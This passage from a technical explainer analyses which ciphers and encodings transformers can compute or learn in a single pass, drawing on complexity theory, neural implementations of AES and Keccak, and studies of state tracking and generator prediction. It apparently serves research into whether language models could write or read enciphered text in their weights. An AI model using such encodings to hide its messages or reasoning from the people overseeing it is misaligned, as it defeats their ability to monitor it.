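Doubling the number of layers extended the reach almost fourfold. The theory predicts some limit for each network but not these numbers. If each layer combined neighbours once, eight layers would be enough for 256 elements, so the deepest network probably hadn't learned the best solution for its size.

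Four-layer networks that wrote down the running product after each element had perfect accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these chains with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Networks that were then trained with reinforcement learning, rewarded only for the final answer, scored 71 to 80 percent with their chains and 1.4 to 1.9 percent without them.

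The theorem predicts the fall to chance for A5, but the fall isn't strong evidence that the task is inherently serial. Erasing the chain had the same effect on addition modulo 60, which a single pass can compute. Once a network has learned to read its answer from the last written product, training puts little pressure on it to learn another method.

The networks without chains also failed on a task that shallow circuits can solve. They scored only 25 percent on products of 128 elements from the group A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100 percent. Counting narrows the answer to four of the group's 60 elements, and the networks seem to have guessed among those four. He and colleagues say that training didn't find the shallow circuit for the rest of the task. They also found that networks stayed at chance when their chains skipped some of the running products. Training may explain this too, because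 a four-layer network should easily be able to work out a few products at a time.

The same caution applies to larger models. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, solved 62 percent of four-element A5 problems when it could reason in writing and at most 3 percent when it could not. Combining four rearrangements takes only two rounds, so a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the low score.

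### Whether TC0 and NC1 are different

The bound on transformers and the theorem about erased chains don't depend on any unproved conjecture. The ceiling of 1/60 for A5 and the claim that no fixed-depth transformer can evaluate logical formulas of every length both depend on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were the same, a shallow circuit could solve the A5 word problem every time, and the ceiling would be 100 percent. For transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, the limit is proved, because tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is outside AC0, as Li and colleagues note.

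Nobody appears to have settled whether TC0 and NC1 differ. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta described it as open whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PTIME contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would also have shown that TC0 and PTIME differ.

AI systems have since solved many problems in complexity theory. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but this question isn't among the main results listed there. In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about circuits that add and multiply instead of handling bits. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

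*Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) recounts one obstacle, a cryptographic barrier found by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich that stops the standard methods at TC0. These methods look for a property that random functions have and simple functions lack. If an efficient test could detect such a property for all of TC0, it could tell any TC0 function from a random one. But cryptographers believe that TC0 contains functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Such functions would defeat the standard methods, and they are also the reason TC0 seems able to compute strong ciphers.

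### Pseudorandom functions in TC0

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function that no efficient procedure can distinguish from a random one using its inputs and outputs. To encrypt a message with a pseudorandom function F, the sender picks a fresh random input r, computes F(r) with the secret key, adds the result to the message, and sends the sum along with r. The receiver computes F(r) with the same key and subtracts it. This works like a Vigenère cipher whose key letters never repeat in a predictable way. If F is in TC0, so are encryption and decryption.

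Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 decades ago. In one of them, the key contains a secret number for each input bit, and the input's bits select which of these numbers to multiply. The function then raises a fixed base to that product, modulo a large prime.

Raising a number to a large power normally takes many squarings in sequence. If the base g is fixed, a circuit can store g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on in advance. To compute g¹³, it multiplies g⁸, g⁴ and g. The circuit then only has to multiply many numbers together and take remainders, and TC0 circuits can do both.

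A large quantum computer could break the Naor–Reingold functions. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) provides an alternative based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding short distances in such a grid seems to be hard even for quantum computers. Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen constructed lattice-based functions in TC0 in 2012, and Qian's version has a stronger security proof with fixed, moderate parameters.

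The function's key is a list of numbers modulo a prime q, and its input is a random table of numbers. A toy version with q = 3, the key (1, 2) and a table with rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2) works as follows:

1. Multiply each row by the key and add up the results modulo 3. The first row gives 0·1 + 1·2 = 2. The other two give 1 and 2, so u = (2, 1, 2).
2. Compute u₁ + u₃, u₂ − u₁ + u₃ and u₃ − u₂ without reducing modulo 3, which gives 4, 1 and 1.
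3. Divide each by 3 and round down, which gives 1, 0 and 0.
4. Add these modulo 3 to get the output, 1.

Each step uses only arithmetic from Chiang's list. Rounding discards information, so it is hard to recover the key from the output. Anyone could try all nine keys of the toy version, but the real one has a long key and at least q rows. Qian also showed that a polynomial-size network with two hidden layers can compute a scaled version of the output.

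This is only a weak pseudorandom function, meaning its outputs look random when the inputs are random but might not when an attacker chooses them. That is enough for the cipher above, because the sender always chooses r at random. The proof shows that anyone who could tell the outputs from random numbers could solve the lattice problems on a quantum computer. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorems, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the lattice problems are hard.

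That uncertainty has recently grown. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page that collects news stories, listed an Anthropic announcement in early December 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in quantum-resistant cryptography. It is unclear from the listing which problems are affected. But a single secure function in TC0 is enough to refute the argument that strong ciphers lie outside TC0, and it doesn't have to be based on lattices.

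### AES as a neural network

The argument fails for AES for a simpler reason. Membership in TC0 depends on how a circuit's depth and size change as the input grows, but AES always encrypts a 128-bit block with a key of at most 256 bits. One finite circuit can compute it, so a theorem about growth with input length can't exclude it. The same reasoning applies to AC0 and to models with a fixed number of bits per number.

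Longer messages don't have to add depth either. In counter mode, a standard way to use AES, the sender encrypts consecutive numbers, starting from a new value for each message. The results form a keystream, which the sender combines with the text. Each part of the keystream depends only on the key and its own number, so a network can compute all the parts in parallel.

We can estimate how many layers AES takes if the weights contain the key. In each round, AES replaces every byte using a 256-entry table. A ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It can detect one particular byte value by counting how many of the eight bits match and subtracting 7, since the result is positive only if all eight match. A single hidden layer can therefore store the table using 256 ReLUs for each byte, one for each possible value.

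The round then combines several bits at a time using XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A second hidden layer can do this with the counting method for parity. Moving bits around and adding a known key need no extra layers. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, so about twenty hidden layers are enough. The model that Fang and Marks fine-tuned on ROT13 has 80 layers.

Gérault and colleagues presented ReLU networks at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2026 that match AES exactly when the inputs are bits. Their code, which the International Association for Cryptologic Research hosts as *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), builds a network that encrypts or decrypts with a given secret key. The basic version encrypts 10,000 blocks in 4.1 milliseconds and decrypts them in 5.4. A version with extra protection takes about 11 milliseconds, compared with 539 for a run of GPT-2 Large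 in the same benchmark.

The protection is necessary because a neural network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1, which AES was not designed to handle. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) explains that an attacker who feeds in such numbers can recover part of the key from the unprotected network. Kim and Lee also broke the protected version of AES-128 with 128 chosen inputs, by exploiting rounding errors in all the common number formats. They then blocked this attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the network rounds it to a bit. These attacks matter for keeping a key secret inside a network, but they don't affect whether the network encrypts ordinary bits correctly.

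### Keccak in threshold gates

Keccak is the function behind the SHA-3 hashing standard. Hashing turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Hashing a secret key together with a counter gives a keystream, so Keccak can be used for encryption even though it isn't itself a cipher. It works on 25 groups of w bits, called lanes, and scrambles them in r rounds. The standard version has 64-bit lanes and 24 rounds.

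Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, used a compiler called Reifier to translate small versions of Keccak into circuits of threshold gates, which compare a weighted count of their inputs with a fixed number. For an input that fits in one block, they found that

depth = 6r + 2

width = 11 · 25 · w

where width is the largest number of gates in any layer. The two extra layers are for input and output. Each round takes six layers:

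| Step in a round | What it does | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Replaces each bit with the XOR of eleven bits | 2 |
| ρ and π (rho and pi) | Move bits to new places | 0 |
| χ (chi) | Combines each bit with two others | 3 |
| ι (iota) | Flips certain bits | 1 |

The counting method for parity determines how many gates θ needs. It uses two layers, and the first has eleven gates for each of the 25·w bits, one for each possible count of ones.

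For the standard version, the formulas give a depth of 6 · 24 + 2 = 146 layers and a width of 11 · 25 · 64 = 17,600 gates. Nobody compiled a circuit of this size. The formulas come from toy instances with few rounds and short lanes, including one with a single round and one-bit lanes. Domunco and colleagues say the constants are artefacts of their compiler. Some of the toy circuits had fewer layers than the formula gives because the compiler skipped ι when it had nothing to flip.

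There are two proposed ways to turn such a circuit into a transformer. One stores all the bits in the vector of a single token and uses only the feed-forward steps, so it needs 146 layers and vectors with at least 17,600 entries. The other gives each gate its own token and uses attention to connect the gates. For standard Keccak, this could take up to 2.6 million tokens, and it assumes that attention can give several tokens a weight of exactly 1 at once. Ordinary attention can't do this because its weights must add up to 1.

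The circuit's depth is the minimum only for a transformer that copies this particular circuit gate by gate, though the paper treats it as the minimum for any transformer. A network of ReLUs could compute θ in one hidden layer and χ in another, with ι built into the weights. At two hidden layers per round, 24 rounds would take 48 hidden layers, which would fit in an 80-layer model. The figure of 146 layers therefore shows that a moderately deep network can compute Keccak, but doesn't rule out a shallower one.

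Longer inputs require more layers because Keccak processes its input one block at a time, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. According to the formulas, each additional block adds 146 layers, so a fixed-depth network built this way has a maximum input length. Hashing the blocks separately and combining the results in pairs would reduce the growth to about 147 layers each time the number of blocks doubles.

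People who knew the algorithms set the weights of both the AES and Keccak networks, directly or with a compiler. A model fine-tuned on examples of plain and enciphered text would have to find similar weights by gradient training, which is much harder.

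## Encodings with a running state

Some encodings much simpler than Keccak also have a running state that changes with every step. Their difficulty for a transformer depends largely on whether the state appears in the text. If it does, attention can fetch it; otherwise the network has to reconstruct it from everything that came before.

### Visible and hidden states

In the autokey cipher that turns LETTER into OPXMXV, the state is the previous letter of the message. A network that is encoding a message has that letter in its input, so it can compute all the cipher letters in parallel, however long the message is.

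Decoding is harder because the ciphertext doesn't contain the previous plain letter. To find the plain letter p(i) in one pass, the network has to work back through the cipher letters c(i), c(i − 1) and so on, all the way to the key:

p(i) = c(i) − c(i − 1) + c(i − 2) − …

The fourth letter, for example, is M − X + P − O + D, or 12 − 23 + 15 − 14 + 3 = −7, which wraps round to 19, the number for T. A transformer could compute this by giving each letter a plus or minus sign according to its position, adding the signed values with attention and reducing the total modulo 26, but it would have to learn a long modular sum.

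A model can avoid the long sum by writing down each plain letter as it decodes, so that the decoded text serves as a chain of thought. Once it has written LETT, it can compute the next letter as X − T = E, where X is the current cipher letter and T is the letter it just wrote. However, a mistake in one letter carries over to the letters after it. If the model writes M instead of L at the start and makes no other mistake, LETTER comes out as MDUSFQ.

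The long sum therefore matters only when a model has to use a text without writing out the plain version, for example to answer a question about it directly. A model that composes its own message in autokey has a related problem. Its output doesn't include the plain letter it needs as the next key, so it has to recover that letter from its own ciphertext or from vectors it computed earlier.

In cipher-block chaining, a standard way to encrypt long messages with a block cipher such as AES, encoding is the harder direction. The sender combines each message block P(i) with the previous cipher block C(i − 1) before encrypting it:

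C(i) = E(P(i) ⊕ C(i − 1))

P(i) = D(C(i)) ⊕ C(i − 1)

Here ⊕ is XOR, E encrypts a block with the key, and D decrypts it. A toy version uses single letters as blocks (numbered from A = 0), addition in place of XOR, and the affine table 3x + 1 in place of AES. To encode LETTER with the starting letter D, the sender computes 3·(11 + 3) + 1 = 43, which wraps round to 17, or R. The sender needs this R to encode the next letter, and the full result is RMQCTF. To decode the Q, the receiver reverses the table to get 5, then subtracts the M before it (12) to get −7, which wraps round to 19, or T. Decoding each letter requires only its cipher letter and the one before it, both already in the ciphertext, so a network can decode every position at once.

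If AES takes about twenty hidden layers, a network needs only slightly more than that to decrypt a chained message with any number of blocks. Encrypting ten blocks and outputting only the last one would take about 200 layers if the network followed the chain step by step. As with autokey, writing out the intermediate results removes the problem, because the network can then read each finished cipher block.

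### A recurrent network and the Enigma machine

Some ciphers have a state that appears in neither the message nor the ciphertext. The Enigma machine sent each letter through three wired wheels, and at least one wheel turned with every letter. The positions of the wheels were the state, and they determined the substitution table for each letter.

Recurrent networks seem well suited to such a cipher because their memory can hold the state. Sam Greydanus trained one on a simplified Enigma for *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The machine always used the same wheels and an empty plugboard, and a three-letter key set only the wheels' starting positions. This left 26³ = 17,576 settings, compared with about 10²³ for the wartime machine. The network received the key followed by 14 cipher letters and had to produce the original letters. The messages were random, so it couldn't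 raise its score by guessing English words.

The network had a memory of 3,000 numbers and more than 30 million weights. Its accuracy jumped after roughly 100,000 training steps and passed 99 percent at around 500,000. The network also deciphered 20 messages encrypted with the key KEY, which Greydanus had kept out of the training data to check whether the network had memorised each key separately.

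This test is weaker than it looks, because the network may have memorised what each wheel position does to each letter. The wheels turn in the same way whatever the message is, so a message with the key KEX goes through nearly all the same positions as one with the key KEY, one letter later. Every position in the test had therefore probably come up in training under other keys. A table covering 26 letters at each of the 17,576 positions has 456,976 entries, and the network saw about ten million messages, so an average entry came up about 300 times. The test does show that the network could work out the wheel positions from a new key.

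Enigma's wheel positions depend only on the key and the number of letters already encrypted, so a transformer could calculate them from the position in the text without simulating the machine letter by letter.

Greydanus also trained networks to find keys of one to six letters from matching plain and cipher letters. They succeeded more than 99 percent of the time for Vigenère and more than 95 percent for autokey. Autokey is harder because the key affects only the first few letters, while a Vigenère key repeats throughout the text.

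### Shortcuts through a state machine

A transformer has no memory that it updates symbol by symbol. Even so, it can follow a running state in far fewer layers than there are symbols, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed for finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule δ for moving between them:

q(t) = δ(q(t − 1), s(t))

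where q(t) is the state after reading symbol s(t). An autokey decoder is a machine with 26 states, in which the cipher letter c moves the machine from state x to state c − x.

The shortcut is to combine the moves before knowing the state. If the cipher letters c and d come one after the other, their joint effect on x is

d − (c − x) = x + (d − c)

The first two letters of OPXMXV, O and P, therefore add 15 − 14 = 1 to the state. The next two, X and M, add 12 − 23 = −11. All four together add −10, which takes the starting letter D (3) to −7, which wraps around to T (19). A network can keep combining neighbours in pairs, as it can with rearrangements of five objects. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can follow any finite-state machine this way, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the text length.

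Many machines have a shortcut whose number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. These machines can be broken down into counters that go round a cycle and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. Autokey decoding needs only two counters, one to track whether the position is odd or even and one to keep the sum modulo 26. Machines that include the A5 word problem have no such shortcut if TC0 and NC1 differ.

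To see whether training could find shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to track the state of each of 19 machines. The sequences were 100 symbols long, and the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. For each machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same length. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as it continued.

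One of these machines was parity, which the networks of Altabaa and colleagues had failed to learn even at a length of eight. Supplying the state after every symbol probably explains much of the difference, because a network can learn the first few states easily and build on them. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements of five objects with many of the states hidden, transformers sometimes failed, while a recurrent network still learned the task. An autokey message supplies every state because its plain letters are the states, whereas an Enigma message supplies none.

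The parity networks also made more mistakes when a sequence had an unusual number of 1s. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had counted the 1s and then learned which totals are odd, so they were unreliable on totals that were rare in training. A network that decodes autokey by adding up the whole text could fail in the same way on rare sums.

### State tracking in pretrained models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) later looked for these shortcuts inside pretrained language models. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. The three-object task is closely related to autokey decoding. With a three-letter alphabet, each cipher letter would swap two of the three possible states, and the three letters would correspond to the three possible swaps of three objects.

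To find out how the models did it, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the model's original vectors for part of the sequence at a single layer. If this brought back the original answer, the restored vectors must have carried the relevant information. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, as we would expect if each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements. They found no sign that any model followed the sequence one step at a time.

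Some models computed the answer entirely by combining groups. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes only a few layers, and then combined groups to get the rest of the answer. Changing the order of the training examples was enough to switch a model from one method to the other. The models that only combined groups tended to learn faster and to be more accurate on longer sequences, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped steeply once sequences were slightly longer than those in training.

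The models combined groups even for three objects, where a fixed number of layers would be enough for any length. So fine-tuning won't necessarily teach a model a method that needs fewer layers, even when one exists. A model fine-tuned on autokey may likewise learn to combine groups and run out of layers on long texts. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out methods but can't prove that a model uses a particular one.

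*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program:

1. The program sets a variable once and never changes it.
2. It can replace the value with a new one, such as x = 4.
3. It can compute the new value from the old one, such as x = x + 5, with the result wrapping round at some maximum.
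4. It can swap the values of two variables.

Autokey decoding sets x to c − x, so it belongs to the third level. The paper proves that an idealised transformer, whose attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, can solve every task up to this level at any length. The fourth level includes the A5 word problem.

Deployed models are less reliable than this suggests. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on long lists of assignments. All four did well on the first two levels, but on the third and fourth their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The test didn't restrict the models to a single pass, so the result is better evidence about tracking a state over a long text than about in-weights computation. The wording of a task also mattered, as smaller pretrained models that were almost perfect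 on one format were close to guessing when the same sequence appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells.

### Predicting a linear generator

A cipher can also keep its running state in a number generator, which starts from the key and produces the keystream. Anyone who knows part of the message can subtract it from the ciphertext to get the matching part of the keystream. If a network can predict later parts of the keystream from this, it can decode the rest of the message.

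A linear congruential generator is one of the simplest kinds. It computes each number from the last with a fixed multiplier a, increment c and modulus m:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + c, modulo m

Given a, c and m, a network needs very little depth for this. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) shows how to set the weights of a one-layer transformer so that it produces each number from the previous one. For the Mersenne Twister, a more complicated generator, the paper's design uses 17 layers and written intermediate steps. In both designs, the network needs longer vectors to generate more numbers. Li and Zeng also trained a transformer to imitate the Mersenne Twister, but they measured its accuracy on the training data. That data had at most 4,096 items, so the transformer could have memorised them.

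*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder task of predicting a generator's output without knowing a and c. Transformers were trained from scratch on sequences from many generators, then tested on new values of a and c, which they had to infer from the numbers in the prompt. When m was fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head could learn the task.

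Two-layer networks handled a fixed modulus m as large as 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Each network trained on about a million sequences of 512 numbers. At this size, only one run out of five reached 100 percent accuracy and stayed there. The number of outputs a network had to see before it could predict accurately grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many.

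The networks succeed because the generator has a weakness. Take a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16. Starting from 0, the generator produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then repeats. The numbers alternate between even and odd, so their last binary digit repeats every two steps. The last two digits repeat every four steps, and the last three every eight. For generators like this one, whose modulus is a power of 2 and which produce every number before repeating, the lowest k digits always repeat every 2ᵏ steps.

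To predict the number after 8, a network can therefore look eight places back from the answer and find 3, which is 0011 in binary. The answer must end in the same three digits, 011, so only its first digit is unknown. The number eight places before the 8 was 0, so the first digit flipped over that distance. If it flips again, the answer is 1011, or 11, which is correct.

Tao and colleagues found this digit-by-digit method inside the one-layer network for m = 2,048:

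1. The embedding groups numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4, 8 and so on, which reveals their binary digits.
2. Attention looks back by the largest power of 2 that fits in the sequence so far, and less strongly by half that distance. This allows the network to copy the lowest digits.
3. Attention also gives small weights to other positions, and the feed-forward step uses the information from them to work out the higher digits.

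When the researchers blocked attention to all but the most strongly weighted position, the network could still copy the low digits but not the higher ones. Its accuracy also rose in steps, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and so on, as each doubling of the sequence let it attend twice as far back.

In a further experiment, the modulus was also unknown. Six-layer networks trained on 32,768 moduli could predict sequences with new moduli up to 2¹⁶, although here the researchers measured how many outputs a network needed to reach 60 percent accuracy rather than 100 percent. Networks with fewer than three layers did far worse at every modulus where the researchers compared depths. They say it is unclear whether shallower networks can't express a solution or training doesn't find it.

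If the network isn't given the modulus, m, it also has to estimate m and choose the right kind of digits, since binary digits don't help if m is a power of 3. One attention head in the first layer attended to the largest numbers in the sequence, which are usually just below m. When Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024 even though the real modulus was 2,048. Other heads specialised in particular prime factors. Without the head for multiples of 14, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits for a modulus of 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7².

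### Permuted generators with hidden states

Each output of a linear generator is its complete state, so the low digits are easy to see. A permuted congruential generator updates its state with the same formula but outputs only a scrambled part of that state. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses this type of generator by default.

Suppose the generator has a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, and its current state is 10110010 01101101. It combines the two halves with XOR to get 11011111. The first three bits of the state, 101, are the number 5, so it moves the last five bits of the result to the front and outputs 11111110. Each output has 256 possible states, and mixing the faster-changing bits with slower ones hides the short cycles of the low bits.

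Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, found that transformers could predict these generators too. They trained four-layer networks from scratch and again tested them on new values of a and c. With a 16-bit state, the networks' predictions were nearly perfect after 128 outputs. When a linear generator of the same size hid even more of its state, revealing only the top bit of each number, a network still predicted that bit correctly 95 percent of the time after about 256 outputs.

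For states of 14 to 22 bits, the number of outputs a network needed to reach 90 percent accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus. The table lists this number and the accuracy at the end of the training length for the three largest moduli.

| Modulus | Half the square root | Position of the predicted output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁸ | 256 | 512 | 99.1% |
| 2²⁰ | 512 | 640 | 97.0% |
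| 2²² | 1,024 | 1,279 | 92.6% |

For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, the networks also needed a curriculum to learn within the training budget, meaning that they started with easier examples. A network trained only on the modulus 2²⁰ was still at 4 percent accuracy after 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli solved this by starting from a network that had already learned 2¹⁸ and mixing in some sequences with the smaller modulus. A longer run without a curriculum might also have worked.

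Nobody has fully explained how these networks recover enough of the hidden state. Their accuracy rises at powers of 2, so they probably still exploit repeating digits. Their embeddings also group numbers by how many runs of zeros their binary forms contain and how long those runs are. Rotating a number's bits doesn't change this pattern, so the networks can use it to get around part of the scrambling.

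In both generator studies, the networks trained only on number sequences and inferred a and c from the prompt. A language model fine-tuned on a cipher with one fixed key could instead store a and c in its weights, but it wouldn't see the generator's outputs unless it also had some of the plain text. The results show what transformers can learn about hidden states, but they don't directly measure what fine-tuning can teach a language model.

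NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, a network would need to see about 2⁶³ outputs, or nine billion billion, before it could predict the next one. This extrapolates from states of at most 22 bits and could be far off. The growth rate also depends on how accurate the predictions must be. When Tao and Barkeshli required only that accuracy reach a fixed multiple of chance, the number of outputs needed grew roughly as the cube root of the modulus, which would still mean trillions at 128 bits.

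Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers the state of this 128-bit generator from only 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attacker must already know the multiplier and the exact scrambling rule, which the networks have to learn. The 2⁶³ figure is therefore an estimate of how far the networks' method would scale, and the generator is much easier to break.

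## Whether a learned encoding works on longer texts

A model that deciphers every test message correctly may fail on a longer one, because different rules can give the same results at every length it has seen. Suppose we fine-tune a model on the Vigenère keyword DOG, but no training message has more than three letters. The keyword DOGCAT would produce the same ciphertexts. Their ciphertexts first differ at the fourth letter, where the second T of LETTER becomes W under DOG and V under DOGCAT. A network that has learned a transposition as a separate list of source positions for each length also fails at any new length.

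Larger models don't reliably avoid this. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with models of 50 million to 3 billion weights. None of them could add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit addition, but training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60 digits. To predict which encodings will carry over, we need to know which rules a transformer can apply in the same way at every length.

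### Short programs in RASP-L

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, studied this by writing tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small programming language with operations like a transformer's. Each line of a program produces a list with one entry per token. It can apply the same function to every entry, as the feed-forward step does, or combine entries from earlier positions that pass some comparison, as attention does. The language has no loops or branches, so a program has the same number of lines for every text length. Each line fits into at most one layer.

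For ciphers, the most important restriction in RASP-L is on arithmetic with positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first and move to the next or previous position, but it can't add, double or halve positions. Zhou and colleagues excluded this arithmetic because they expected position vectors that support it at length 20 to stop working at length 50.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that gives wrong answers on longer inputs. The conjecture uses the program's existence to predict how the trained network will behave, and doesn't claim that the network contains the program.

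In 2023 they tested it on small transformers trained from scratch. An answer was correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Short RASP-L program known? | Training lengths | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Up to 50 | Near perfect at 100 |
| Copying a string without repeats | Yes | Up to 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | No | Various | Failed |
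| Adding decimal numbers | No | Various | At chance from 5 tokens beyond training |
| Parity | No | Various | At chance from 5 tokens beyond training |

The two copying tasks differ only in whether symbols repeat. When they do, the network can't find its place by searching for the symbol it just wrote, so it needs exact positions, as it does in reversal. Counting didn't generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length.

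Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the conjecture. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will keep working.

### C-RASP

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a theorem by using a more precise language, C-RASP. Its programs count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare the result with a constant. For example, #E − #T > 0 means the text so far contains more Es than Ts. Programs can also combine such tests with AND, OR and NOT. An extended version, for models with position vectors, can look back a fixed distance and use any property of a position that repeats in a cycle,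 such as whether the position is a multiple of three.

Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a program in this extended version, transformers trained on it will generalize once the training examples are long enough. The proof assumes an idealized kind of training and shows that transformers trained on longer and longer inputs settle on a single algorithm. It does not guarantee this for ordinary gradient training.

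They also proved that two simple tasks, parity and flip-flop, have no program even in the extended version of C-RASP. Parity is hard to train even at short lengths. In the flip-flop task, the model must report which of two symbols appeared most recently, however many filler symbols followed it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' hand-built transformer computes parity at every length, so a transformer can compute some tasks that have no C-RASP program.

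Experiments suggest that training usually fails on tasks outside the language, although the theorem doesn't prove that it must. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns with a C-RASP program and fell steadily with length for the others. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) reports the same kind of failure for tasks that contain parity or the flip-flop task as a special case.

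### Verdicts for the encodings

These experiments used simple stand-in tasks rather than ciphers. But for several encodings, we can write a C-RASP program or show that none exists.

A fixed substitution needs only 26 rules of the form "if the current letter is A, output D". Autokey encoding also needs the previous letter, which is a fixed distance back. A Vigenère cipher with the keyword DOG needs the remainder when the position is divided by three, which repeats in a cycle. The theorem therefore covers all three ciphers.

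Whether a learned Vigenère cipher works on longer texts depends on the position signal. With the keyword AB, a message of only As encrypts to ABABAB and so on, and the last letter of the ciphertext is B exactly when the message has an even number of letters. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP can't recognise even-length strings of a single symbol without position information, so it can't compute this cipher without that information either.

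Decoding autokey in a single pass includes parity, the problem of telling whether a count is even or odd, as a special case. Suppose the starting letter is A and the ciphertext consists only of As (0) and Ns (13). The last plain letter is a sum of the cipher letters with alternating signs, but the signs don't matter because −13 and 13 are the same modulo 26. That letter is therefore A if the number of Ns is even and N if it is odd. No C-RASP program can solve parity, so none can decode autokey. In the closest test, the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track three objects did fail just beyond the training length.

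The flip-flop task appears in codes with a switch, such as one where one symbol turns capitals on and another turns them off. To decode a letter, the network has to identify which of the two symbols came last, however far back it is.

The verdicts on reversal and transposition are inferences from the restrictions on RASP-L. Both encodings require arithmetic on positions to find each source letter. Zhou and colleagues give halving a position as an example of what RASP-L forbids, and the even-odd reordering requires doubling a position. Reordering letters within fixed-size blocks is much easier, because positions within a block repeat in a cycle and each source letter is nearby.

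In the table, "proved" means that a theorem about C-RASP settles whether a program exists. A "yes" also assumes idealized training, and a "no" is a prediction that training will fail.

| Encoding | Should it work on longer texts? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed substitution | Yes | Proved |
| Vigenère, fixed keyword, with position vectors | Yes | Proved |
| Vigenère, keyword AB, without position vectors | No | Proved |
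| Autokey, encoding | Yes | Proved |
| Autokey, decoding in one pass | No | Proved; transformers failed in tests on parity |
| Code with a capitals switch | No | Proved; transformers failed in tests on the flip-flop task |
| Reordering within fixed blocks | Yes, if the output lags by a block | Proved |
| Reversal of the whole text | No | Inference |
| Columnar transposition | No | Inference |

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* proves that an idealized transformer generalizes to longer inputs when each predicted token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. This also supports the contrast between substitution and autokey decoding, because substitution meets the condition and decoding autokey in one pass doesn't.

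The favourable verdicts rest on the assumption that the letter to be encoded is at the current position or a fixed distance from it. A chatbot asked to encipher a paragraph usually writes the ciphertext after the paragraph, so it also has to track which letter of the original comes next. This is the task of copying text with repeated symbols, which the networks in 2023 failed. So a model could learn a substitution table perfectly and still skip or repeat letters in a long message. A model that composes its own text in a substitution cipher doesn't have this problem.

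### How long the training examples must be

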